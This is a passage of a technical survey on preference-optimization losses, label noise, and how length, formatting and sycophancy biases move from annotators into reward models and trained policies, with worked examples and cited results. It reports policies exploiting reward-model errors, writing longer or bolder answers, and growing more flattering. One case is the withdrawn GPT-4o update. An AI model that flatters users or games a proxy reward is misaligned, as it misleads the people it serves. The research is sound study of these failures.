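| True objective | 1.00 | 22,000 | 1.00 | 22,000 |
| rDPO | −0.50 | 0.0067 | 1.00 | 22,000 |
| DPO | −0.30 | 0.052 | 0.57 | 300 |
| cDPO | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 29 |

rDPO recovers the quality difference perfectly when the lengths match. It recovers the length bias just as perfectly, and so does the most harm to the short answer. cDPO does the least harm, but it also learns only a third of the real difference between the equally long answers. The smoothing shrinks both.

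More labels make the wrong ranking more certain. With 15 labels on the first pair, the short answer wins a majority about 28% of the time, because chance sometimes outweighs the bias. With 101 labels it wins about 7% of the time, and with 1,001 almost never. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also cite evidence from supervised learning that a larger dataset does not reliably prevent a model from amplifying bias.

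Raising the assumed flip rate to cover bias as well as carelessness can make the bias worse. In the example, raising rDPO's assumed rate from 20% to 40% would lower the learned preference for the short answer from 38% to 13%, because the correction moves every preference away from one half and this one is already on the wrong side of one half. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) comes close to raising the rate in this way when it attributes noise to both cognitive errors and social biases and describes them with a single rate below one half.

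*DeDPO* (2026) reports a result that fits this argument for image generators trained on preference labels from a vision-language model instead of people. With labels from one such model, plain DPO scored higher than label smoothing, IPO and a distributionally robust loss. The paper's explanation is that the synthetic labels differ from human preferences through systematic bias rather than random noise. The comparison did not vary bias and noise separately, so it is suggestive at most.

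### Conservative losses and a larger KL penalty

The example also gives a reason to use cDPO. If a loss produces smaller leads, the policy exploits the bias less, and perhaps developers should care more about that than about why it happens. But a developer can also shrink every lead by raising $\beta$ or stopping earlier. cDPO is a remedy for bias only if it gives better true quality than these alternatives at the same KL divergence.

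When a prompt has only two possible responses, the favoured response and the KL divergence from the reference policy together determine the policy. Losses that favour the same response therefore give the same true quality at equal divergence. Across many such prompts, they can differ only in how they distribute the divergence. To see how much this matters, suppose half the prompts offer a short and a long answer, half offer two equally long answers, and the reference policy picks each answer half the time. Quality is the probability of giving the better answer.

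| Loss | $\beta$ | Short answer chosen | Better answer chosen, equal lengths | Average quality | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| rDPO | 0.10 | 0.7% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| DPO | 0.10 | 5% | 99.7% | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| cDPO | 0.10 | 15% | 97% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| DPO | 0.17 | 15% | 97% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| rDPO | 0.29 | 15% | 97% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| DPO | 0.25 | 23% | 91% | 0.57 | 0.27 |

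cDPO looks clearly better than the other two at the same $\beta$, but the three are almost indistinguishable at the same divergence. Plain DPO with a still larger $\beta$ does slightly better than any of them. The table also shows a small example of overoptimization. As $\beta$ falls from 0.25 to 0.10, the DPO policy moves further from the reference and its average quality drops from 0.57 to 0.52, even though there is no sampling error.

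The equivalence is weaker for large leads, because cDPO compresses them more than small ones. If the taste for length were worth 5 points instead of 1.5, the long answer's learned lead would be 4 points under rDPO, 1.32 under DPO and 0.72 under cDPO. These are 4.0, 2.3 and 2.2 times the lead each method learns on the equal-length pair. So cDPO may have a small advantage over plain DPO when the bias is much larger than typical differences in quality. Comparing final scores at a single $\beta$ can't show whether it does in practice.

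An economic model gives the same reason to expect a larger penalty to help. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the learned reward as $\alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is the probability that an answer is acceptable and $s$ is a spurious feature favored in the preference data. When the penalty is weak, the spurious part can dominate the choice of answers, so Gans recommends a larger penalty as a precaution. But the penalty divides both parts by the same number, so increasing it limits the damage without making the reward more accurate.

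### Filters that remove suspicious pairs

Some methods discard pairs whose labels look wrong instead of changing how the loss treats them. Between rounds of training, for instance, ROPO drops the pairs with the highest loss. Filtering could remove biased labels if only a minority of annotators have the bias. Suppose one annotator in five has the example's taste for length and the rest judge by quality. Before any flips, the short answer wins 66% of the labels, so a model trained on them ranks it first. Labels for the long answer then have the highest loss, and a filter removes them.

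If most annotators share the bias, the same filter tends to remove correct labels. In the original example, the model ranks the long answer first, so the highest losses belong to the 43% of labels that favour the short one, which are correct by the true objective. If every pair in the dataset were like this one, dropping the 20% with the highest loss would reduce the short answer's share from 43% to 28%. Plain DPO on the remaining pairs would then multiply the short answer's odds by about 0.00009, far worse than the 0.052 without filtering. The effect would usually be smaller in a real dataset, which also contains flipped labels on easy pairs that may have higher losses and be dropped first.

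In at least one setting, trained judges follow a bias even when the correct label goes against it. *Style over Substance* (2026) audits judge models that predict which of two descriptions of an emotion people prefer. The systems that wrote the descriptions had win rates from 32% to 79%, and a rule based on past win rates matched the human label on 66% of pairs. When the human label contradicted this rule, the trained judges' predictions matched the rule 63–80% of the time. A filter that relied on such a judge would flag most of those human labels as errors. The paper does not test a filter, so it is unknown how much this would harm a trained policy.

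### Flip rates that depend on the pair

Another reply is that a single flip rate is too crude, and that a model of when annotators err could capture their biases. The pair-specific flip rates that Xu and colleagues estimate are part of a method they call flipping-aware DPO, or FA-DPO. A logistic regression predicts the flip rate $\varepsilon_x$ from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the policy and their implicit rewards. The policy then minimizes

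$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FA\text{-}DPO}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

This is the maximum-likelihood loss that cDPO approximates, but with a separate noise rate estimated for each pair. A pair with an estimated rate of one half has no effect on the policy. Above one half, the gradient changes sign, and training moves the policy towards the response the label rejected.

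In the example, a flip rate of 66% would explain how a true preference of 73% for the short answer became a recorded 43%, so reversing labels seems to be the right correction for length bias there. But in a pair with the same two lengths where the long answer is better, most labels are already right, and reversing them would do harm. FA-DPO's length features ignore which response is longer, so the regression can't use length to distinguish the two pairs.

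Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on simulated label flips. They used a randomly initialized logistic model to give each pair a flip probability, reversed the label wherever that probability exceeded 0.8, and adjusted the logistic model until it flipped the intended share of the data. FA-DPO estimated the flip rates from length features alone. The table shows results with 40% of labels flipped. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly, and the win rate is against the initial model, as judged by another language model.

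| Policy and dataset | Measure, % | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | Accuracy | 51.9 | 53.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | Win rate | 64.4 | 67.1 | 57.8 | 69.8 |
| Pythia-1B, HH Golden | Accuracy | 58.6 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 98.8 |
| Pythia-1B, HH Golden | Win rate | 26.9 | 49.1 | 54.1 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | Accuracy | 65.0 | 65.7 | 64.0 | 78.9 |
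| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | Win rate | 56.1 | 56.1 | 55.9 | 68.5 |

These are large gains, and they show that a uniform correction can fail when flips cluster in particular pairs. rDPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback was below chance. But 60% of the pairs kept their original labels, which probably gave the policy enough good evidence to detect the flipped labels.

The paper's theory also needs a good starting point. One theorem shows that FA-DPO has the same optimum on flipped data as ordinary training has on clean data, provided the flip model is correct. Another shows that the flip model converges quickly, provided the policy already predicts the true preferences. In practice, the algorithm first trains the flip model for a while, then alternates between training the policy and the flip model. This relies on neural networks learning general patterns before they memorize noisy labels. If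 most annotators prefer longer responses, that preference is also a general pattern, so the policy would presumably learn it early and the flip model would treat it as correct.

Without added flips, Pythia-1B's win rate on UltraFeedback was 66.85% with FA-DPO and 67.00% with DPO. So this test gives no sign that FA-DPO removed any biases already in the dataset, although the judge may have shared some of them.

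### Why labels cannot identify the bias

A developer could give the flip model a signed feature so that it could represent errors in favour of the longer response. But the same labels would then fit two accounts of what people want, one in which they prefer longer responses and one in which the labels favour those responses by mistake.

Suppose that the short answer really is 1 point better, and that the annotators' taste for length is an error worth 1.5 points. Now suppose instead that users share this taste, so that the long answer is half a point better and the annotators are right. In both cases annotators choose the short answer 38% of the time, and random flips bring its share to 43%. The same is true of every other pair, because labels depend only on the sum of true reward and bias. Any dataset is therefore as probable in one case as in the other, and no loss, flip model or amount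 of data can distinguish them. At $\beta = 0.1$, however, the right policy would multiply the odds of the short answer by 22,000 in the first case and by 0.0067 in the second.

Users might well partly share the taste. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. If 1 of the 1.5 points reflects what users want, the two answers in the example are equally good.

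Pairs of equal length can teach a model about accuracy or tone without interference from the bias, but they don't resolve the ambiguity because they contain no information about how much length itself is worth. Only pairs that differ in length contain that information, and in them it is mixed with the bias.

Researchers on classification with noisy labels had already established a more general form of this limit. They describe noise by a transition matrix, which gives the probability that an item with one true label receives another. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) states that if these probabilities may vary from item to item, noisy examples alone cannot identify them without further assumptions. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) illustrates why by factoring one matrix into two, $T(x) = T_1(x)\,T_2(x)$, which we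 can read as noise added in two stages. An observer who sees only the final labels could treat the labels from the first stage as clean and only the second stage as noise. rDPO does this when the first stage is a bias toward longer responses and the second is random flips.

Classification researchers often estimate noise rates by assuming that the data contain anchor points, which are items whose true class is certain. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) uses this assumption to guarantee a unique solution. For preference data, the nearest equivalent would be pairs where the developer knows which response is better under the true objective.

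The developer can also fill in the missing information with an assumption. *BA-DPO* (2026) adds a bias term to DPO for an attribute that the user names, such as length, with a separate strength for each annotator. During training, this term accounts for part of each preference, so that part need not shape the policy. This can work if the attribute has no value of its own, but if users value some of the extra length, treating the whole preference for length as bias would remove too much. The developer can use the separate strengths to compare annotators, but not to tell how much of a preference they all share is legitimate. The developer must also know which attributes to name, because in the paper's experiments, correcting for length left the bias from a second attribute in place.

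### A small set of trusted labels

Labels from a source without the bias can show whether the main labels are biased. In the example, trusted annotators would choose the short answer 73% of the time, compared with 43% in the main dataset. Even twenty trusted labels on pairs of this kind would have a standard error of only about 10 percentage points, so a 30-point gap would be fairly strong evidence of bias in the main labels.

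Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, use a small trusted set to correct a large number of labels from a teacher model. The teacher labels both the $N$ pairs in the large pool and the $n$ trusted pairs, so its labels on the trusted pairs show how it errs. At each training step, the method combines three gradients:

$$\hat g = a\,g_{\text{trusted}} + b\,g_{\text{pool}} + (1-a-b)\,g_{\text{teacher}}.$$

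Here $g_{\text{trusted}}$ comes from the trusted labels, $g_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's labels on the same pairs, and $g_{\text{pool}}$ from the teacher's labels on the pool. (This $b$ is a weight, not the strength of a bias.) If $B$ is the difference between the teacher's average gradient and the true one, the combined gradient is off by $(1-a)B$ on average. Earlier methods set $a = 1$, which removes the bias. But random variation in the small trusted set then causes error that more teacher labels cannot reduce.

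ABC-Align therefore lets $a$ fall below one. With a very large pool, the value that minimizes the expected squared error is

$$a^* = \frac{\|B\|^2}{\|B\|^2 + S/n},$$

where $S$ is the part of the trusted gradient's variance that the teacher's gradient does not predict. A badly biased teacher pushes $a^*$ towards one, and an accurate teacher pushes it towards zero. The method adjusts both weights during training, because it cannot observe these quantities directly.

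When $\|B\|^2$ equals $S/n$, the best choice leaves half the bias in place. This is sensible for estimating a gradient, but it may be less sensible for a policy that will be heavily optimized, because random errors in successive gradients partly cancel, while the remaining bias toward length pushes the policy in the same direction at every step. Frankel and colleagues also describe a variant that drives the bias to zero over time.

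Most of their reward-model tests use symmetric flips, but one uses teachers whose disagreements with people are mostly about verbosity and formatting. They trained the scoring layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the Skywork preference dataset, with trusted labels for 5% of the pairs. The table shows how often each reward model matched held-out labels. PP-SSL is an earlier method that fixes $a$ at one.

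| Teacher | Teacher's agreement with people | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

With the two weakest teachers, pooling the labels was worse than discarding the teacher's labels. ABC-Align was the most accurate with every teacher. Correcting bias can't be the whole reason, because ABC-Align gained five points over the trusted labels alone even when the teacher agreed with people only at chance level. It also did better with the second-best teacher than with the best. In a separate test with DPO on UltraFeedback, again with 5% trusted labels, preference accuracy was 72% with ABC-Align, 69% with PP-SSL and 64% with trusted labels alone. The teacher's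 errors in that test were symmetric flips at a rate of 10%, so the result is little evidence about bias.

All these tests treat the dataset's own labels as the truth, both for the trusted set and for evaluation. If the annotators also favoured long answers, ABC-Align would train the model towards that preference and its measured accuracy would still improve. The main results for reward models and DPO report preference accuracy rather than gold reward at increasing KL divergence, so they do not show whether the correction delays or reduces overoptimization.

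A trusted set helps only if its labels lack the bias. In one of the paper's experiments, on grade-school mathematics, the trusted signal was whether the final answer was correct, which no annotator's taste could affect. Open-ended writing has no such check, so a developer would need judgements from people whose considered preferences define the true objective, including how long they want answers to be.

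## Length bias and sycophancy in preference data

Real preference labels contain biases like the one in the previous section's invented example of short and long answers. Researchers have traced several of these biases from labels or reward models to trained policies. The biases involve length, formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Correcting for random label flips does not remove them, so the researchers propose remedies that use other information.

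### Length

In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a dataset of Reddit summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. Park, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on each dataset with DPO (*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, 2024). Although preferred responses were only 5–8% longer than rejected ones, the trained policies wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. A smaller $\beta$ made the answers even longer.

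Their remedy subtracts a price of $\alpha$ per token from the reward, so that the policy maximizes $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the length of the response. Repeating the DPO derivation with this reward gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big),$$

where $m$ is the usual margin. Length now accounts for part of each preference, and the margin has to account only for the rest. If annotators lean towards length with strength $b$ per token and the developer sets $\alpha = b$, the margin that best fits the labels is the true difference in quality. The labels do not reveal $b$, however, so the developer has to choose $\alpha$.

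The extra term makes the gradient depend on which response is longer. At a margin of zero and $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair has a weight of 0.62 if the preferred response is 50 tokens shorter and 0.38 if it is 50 tokens longer. Each of DPO, cDPO and rDPO would give both pairs the same weight.

Raising the KL penalty $\beta$ can also shorten answers, so it is useful to compare the length term with ordinary DPO at equal answer length. Park and colleagues found that policies trained with the length term and a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those from ordinary DPO at $\beta = 0.5$, but had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. They were also further from the reference policy in KL divergence. Unlike a larger $\beta$, which restrains every change to the policy, the length term lets the policy keep changing in ways other than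 length.

The dialogue runs also come close to a direct test of overoptimization. At $\beta = 0.1$, ordinary DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the initial model's. Length and KL divergence then kept growing, but the win rate did not improve further. With the length term, the win rate rose steadily over two epochs and ended higher, with less than 40% of the divergence and answers almost half as long. GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher, so a win for the shorter ones is more convincing. The experiment used only one model size and 256 prompts per evaluation.

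The labels' bias towards longer responses may not explain the whole increase. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of the reward's variance on the policy's own responses. The policy was therefore exploiting an error that was barely visible in the training pairs.

### Measuring reliance on a feature

Longer responses often contain more information, so a correlation between length and reward doesn't prove that a model rewards length for its own sake. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for such biases with counterfactual pairs, two versions of a response that differ mainly in one feature: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy or vagueness.

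A language model made 100 pairs for each feature by rewriting a response to add the feature, then rewriting the result to remove it. The test compares the two rewritten versions, so any general effect of rewriting should apply to both. The sycophancy prompts state an opinion, for instance that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Most of the vagueness prompts are research questions that call for specific answers. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote served as the human preference.

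The paper evaluates four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference collection, and three proprietary models used as judges. It reports skew, which is how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, which is how often its choice differs from the human majority. Models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the more verbose one in 60.1%. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the features, and it exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness among the reward models.

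The gap between a model's skew and people's is a better measure of bias than miscalibration, because a model that chose at random would disagree with people half the time without favouring any feature. For the reward models, this gap averaged 20.5 percentage points. They chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, yet disagreed with people on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. The proprietary judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who use such judges to label preference pairs could pass the judges' bias on to a policy.

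Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs to look for the source of the models' biases. Annotators chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one response was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. The responses also differed in other ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of structure or jargon.

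A small imbalance in preference labels can produce a large skew in a reward model's choices. If jargon alone caused that 54.4% preference, the Bradley-Terry model would give it a lead of only 0.18 points. But a reward model with this lead would choose the jargon version of otherwise identical pairs 100% of the time. Some of the apparent amplification may therefore arise because the model always chooses the higher score, while people's choices vary. The difference still matters for training, because best-of-$n$ sampling also picks the highest-scoring response every time. At $\beta = 0.1$, this lead multiplies a response's odds by about 6.

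This cannot be the whole explanation, since people sometimes mildly disliked features that models rewarded. On the counterfactual pairs, the average correlation between a feature and preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used counterfactual responses as a remedy. They took training pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. The original preferred response kept its label. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models.

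After fine-tuning, the average gap in skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The benefit varied a good deal by feature:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before the remedy, the reward models scored structured responses higher about as often as people preferred them, and sycophantic ones somewhat less often, so there was no excess preference for either to remove.

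The design of the new pairs probably contributed to this. The feature appears only in the response labelled as worse, so lowering the feature's reward always improves the fit to those pairs, even after the model's preference for it has fallen to the human level. Adding pairs in which people judged the feature helpful could limit the reduction.

The remedy left average scores on RewardBench almost unchanged. The paper's end-to-end evaluation stopped there, without optimizing a policy against the corrected models.

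### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced a formatting bias from labels to policies. They started with up to 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and removed those that contained bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred response had the formatting and the rejected response was the same text without it. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version of a test response.

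| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Prefers bold, % | Prefers lists, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |

The researchers had added at most about 500 pairs to reach the 0.70% share. Flipping that share of labels at random would lower a 90% preference only to 89.4%.

But the result depends partly on the experiment's design. The researchers had removed the other pairs with bold text or lists, so the added pairs supplied nearly all the direct evidence about formatting. In an ordinary dataset, a few hundred biased pairs would supply a smaller share of that evidence, because many other pairs would also contain formatting, especially common kinds such as lists.

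The researchers next optimized policies against the biased reward models. In best-of-$n$ sampling from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a reward model biased towards both patterns raised the share of answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% as $n$ grew, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The baseline reward model also increased both patterns, so removing formatted pairs from its training data did not make it neutral.

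They also trained a model whose responses were less heavily formatted in three ways: offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO. Offline DPO used one batch of responses. Iterative DPO repeatedly sampled new responses from the current policy and had the reward model label them. PPO also learned from new responses sampled from the policy.

| Policy | Answers with bold, % | Answers with lists, % | Length-controlled win rate, % | Grade-school maths, % |
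|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 |

Iterative DPO had about as much formatting bias after 20,000 prompts as offline DPO had after 60,000. Iterative DPO trains on fresh samples, which give the policy repeated chances to learn features the reward model overrates, such as bold text, and adding bold text is easier than improving an answer.

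It is less clear whether this is overoptimization, because the win rate rose along with the formatting. GPT-4 judged those comparisons, and in a separate test GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version of otherwise identical responses 89.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The benchmark adjusts for length but not for bold text, so formatting may account for part of the gain. Mathematics scores, which do not depend on a judge's preferences, rose under iterative DPO and fell under PPO.

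In two examples, formatting alone reversed GPT-4's ranking. One asked for the length of a building's shadow. GPT-4 ranked one answer below another, but ranked it higher after the researchers added bold formatting without changing its content.

To remove the bias, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two scores, one for quality and one for formatting patterns such as bold text and lists, so that their sum fit the preference labels. An extra penalty reduced the quality score's correlation with a count of the pattern and increased the pattern score's. When both bold text and lists were counted, the preference for bold fell from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed close to the original model's or improved. Deleting every pair with bold text or lists removed the bias about as well, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the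 reward model less accurate.

Like BA-DPO, this method corrects only the patterns that a developer names. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model that other researchers had corrected for several known biases, but not for formatting. Its preference for lists was 84%, up from 68.5% in the original model.

### When optimization amplifies agreement

Sycophancy is harder to count than bold text, and agreeing with a user is often right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) therefore defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief the user has expressed, and examines when optimizing a reward makes this more common.

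For a prompt that contains a false belief, divide the reference policy's responses into those that agree with the user and those that do not. Let $M_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing responses and $M_0$ its average over the rest. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by

$$\frac{M_1}{M_0}.$$

Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when $M_1$ exceeds $M_0$, that is, when agreeing responses are overrepresented among high-reward responses. (The paper's $\beta$ is the inverse of the penalty used here.) The probability of agreement changes little if the reference policy almost always or almost never agrees. A model that is confident of the facts has few agreeing responses for optimization to amplify.

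Under weak optimization, only the average rewards matter, so agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses have the higher average. Under strong optimization, a few extreme rewards can determine the outcome. Shapira and colleagues prove that the effect on agreement can reverse as optimization increases. In an invented example, suppose every correcting response has a reward of 1, while agreeing responses have a reward of 0 except for one in a hundred that gets 3. With weaker optimization ($\beta = 1$), the odds of agreement fall by more than half. With stronger optimization ($\beta = 1/3$), they rise fourfold. A developer who tested only $\beta = 1$ would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

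Best-of-$n$ sampling behaves similarly, except that only the ranking of rewards matters. With $n = 100$, a response at the 99th percentile of reward becomes 37 times as likely, while one at the 90th percentile almost disappears. Agreement increases if agreeing responses are more common at the very top of the ranking than overall.

### From annotators to a reward for agreement

In theory, the labels also determine the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses. If the Bradley-Terry model describes annotators correctly and data are unlimited, this gap equals the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing response, averaged over all comparisons between the two types.

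Responses that agree with a user's false claim can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than responses that disagree. Suppose agreeing responses win 60% of the labels in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where the claim is obviously false. They win 54% of labels overall, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so weak optimization would make agreement slightly less common. If random flips then reverse 20% of the labels, the two win rates become 56% and 20.6%, and the average log-odds rise to +0.08.

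In this example, random flips turn a small penalty for agreement into a small reward, because they shrink strong preferences more than weak ones. A correction such as rDPO could restore the penalty, but only because the annotators' preferences were right on average before the flips.

Annotators might favour agreement because it feels supportive, and may do so more strongly when they are under strain. They may also share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes are a worse problem when the person who wrote a prompt also labels the responses, since independent annotators are less likely to hold the same false belief.

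### Measuring the reward for agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are using factual questions to which a user adds a wrong answer or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses. Those written to support the user's view had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

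The researchers then sampled new responses from a different model and used the reward model to select the ones it scored highest. Sycophancy increased with the number of samples on prompts where the measured gap favoured agreement, and decreased on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

The same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses, so some agreement between the two was likely. The test shows mainly that a gap measured on one model's responses predicts what happens to another's. It does not establish that biased annotators caused the gap, since a small reward model may fail to identify the correct answer for other reasons. The instructions could also have changed the tone or length of the responses, and the researchers did not control for either.

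### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents sycophancy from increasing is

$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \log\frac{M_1}{M_0}\right\}.$$

In the fourfold example at $\beta = 1/3$, the penalty is 0.47 points. It returns the odds of agreement to their original value without changing the relative probabilities within either group of responses. The paper proves that, among policies no more sycophantic than the reference policy, the resulting policy is closest to the one ordinary training would produce.

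Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers suggest a single penalty for all prompts that state false beliefs. They did not test this, but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy in best-of-$n$ sampling. A developer would need to detect agreement, which is difficult when a response only hints at it. A policy could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, in which case the new reward would also be flawed.

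### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model too flattering. OpenAI explained that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues consider this kind of account consistent with their theory.

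A moderate change in weights can reverse a preference. Suppose the main reward scores an honest correction half a point above a flattering answer, while user ratings score the flattering answer one point higher. If ratings make up 30% of the combined reward, the correction still leads by 0.05 points. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 points, and with $\beta = 0.1$ its odds rise by a factor of 2.7.

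Users were also rating answers to their own prompts, which is when Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest. Correcting for accidental clicks would not have removed such a bias. OpenAI's account of its own mistake is not a controlled experiment, so it cannot show how much each change contributed.

### Legitimate preferences for length and agreement

As with length, all these remedies could reduce a preference that is partly legitimate. For example, a numbered list suits a recipe, and a user who is right should be told so. Each remedy needs a standard for how much of the feature is appropriate, as well as information that a flip rate cannot provide.

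| Remedy | Information the developer adds | Standard for the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Length term, Park and colleagues | Response lengths and a price per token | Whatever the chosen price allows |
| Counterfactual pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues | A named feature and rewritten responses; human votes to check the result | How often people prefer it |
| Two-score reward model, Zhang and colleagues | Counts of named patterns | No correlation with the quality score |
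| Agreement penalty, Shapira and colleagues | An agreement detector and knowledge of which beliefs are false | The reference policy's rate of agreement |

Zhang and colleagues set the strictest standard by treating any preference between two versions that differ only in formatting as bias. They argue that even a genuine human preference for formatting can cause problems once a policy exploits it. But Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people and reward models largely agreed about structure, and that training against structure made them disagree more. Pushing the preference for lists to 50% would probably remove something people want.

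Using human preference as the standard avoids this problem but, like ABC-Align's trusted labels, treats any bias people share as correct. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, so a reward model could match their choices perfectly and still reward sycophancy in many cases.

The agreement penalty addresses the objection more directly because it applies only when the user is wrong. It still permits as much sycophancy as the reference policy had, so a developer who starts from a flattering model would need a larger penalty. It also provides no way to judge flattery about matters of taste, such as praise for a user's poem, where there may be no false belief to correct.

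## Missing comparisons and the limits of label correction

A developer who removed every wrong label, random or biased, would still have labels for only some of the responses a policy can write. The labeled pairs usually come from the reference policy, and training then moves the policy towards responses that the reference policy rarely or never produced. Nobody compared those responses, so their proxy reward is an extrapolation. Wang and colleagues write that a high proxy reward indicates quality early in training, but no longer does once strong optimization reaches responses unlike most of the evaluator's training data. This is how the gold reward could fall in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment even though every label was correct.

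A noise-robust loss cannot supply the missing comparisons. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that the rDPO policy need not converge to the optimal policy, because the pairs come from the starting policy rather than the optimal one. DPO has the same problem.

### The coverage factor in rDPO's guarantee

The estimation bound for rDPO concerns the policy's parameters. A further theorem in the same paper converts parameter error into lost reward. For log-linear policies, it states that

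$$r(\pi^*) - r(\hat\pi) \;\le\; r_{\max}\,\sqrt{\kappa/2}\;\,\big\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\big\|,$$

where $r(\pi)$ is a policy's average true reward, $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the learned and optimal parameters. The norm gives little weight to errors about features that hardly differ between the two responses in a pair. The factor $\kappa$ has to make up for this:

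$$\kappa = \max_{\pi}\,\sup_{v}\;\frac{v^\top \Sigma_{\pi}\, v}{v^\top \Sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}\, v}.$$

Here $\Sigma_\pi$ is the covariance matrix of the features in the responses that $\pi$ generates, and $v$ is any weighted combination of features. If the standard deviation of some combination is ten times as large under another policy as under the reference policy, $\kappa$ is at least 100. The paper's coverage assumption requires every combination to vary at least a little under the reference policy, which keeps $\kappa$ finite.

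The number of pairs that guarantees a loss of at most $\Delta$ is of order

$$\frac{\kappa\, d}{\Delta^2\gamma^2\beta^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2}.$$

Eliminating a 20% flip rate divides this number by 2.8 but leaves $\kappa$ unchanged. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues think it reasonable for $\kappa$ to grow in proportion to the number of parameters $d$. In that case $\kappa d$ would grow as $d^2$, so at 4,000 parameters it would be on the order of 16 million.

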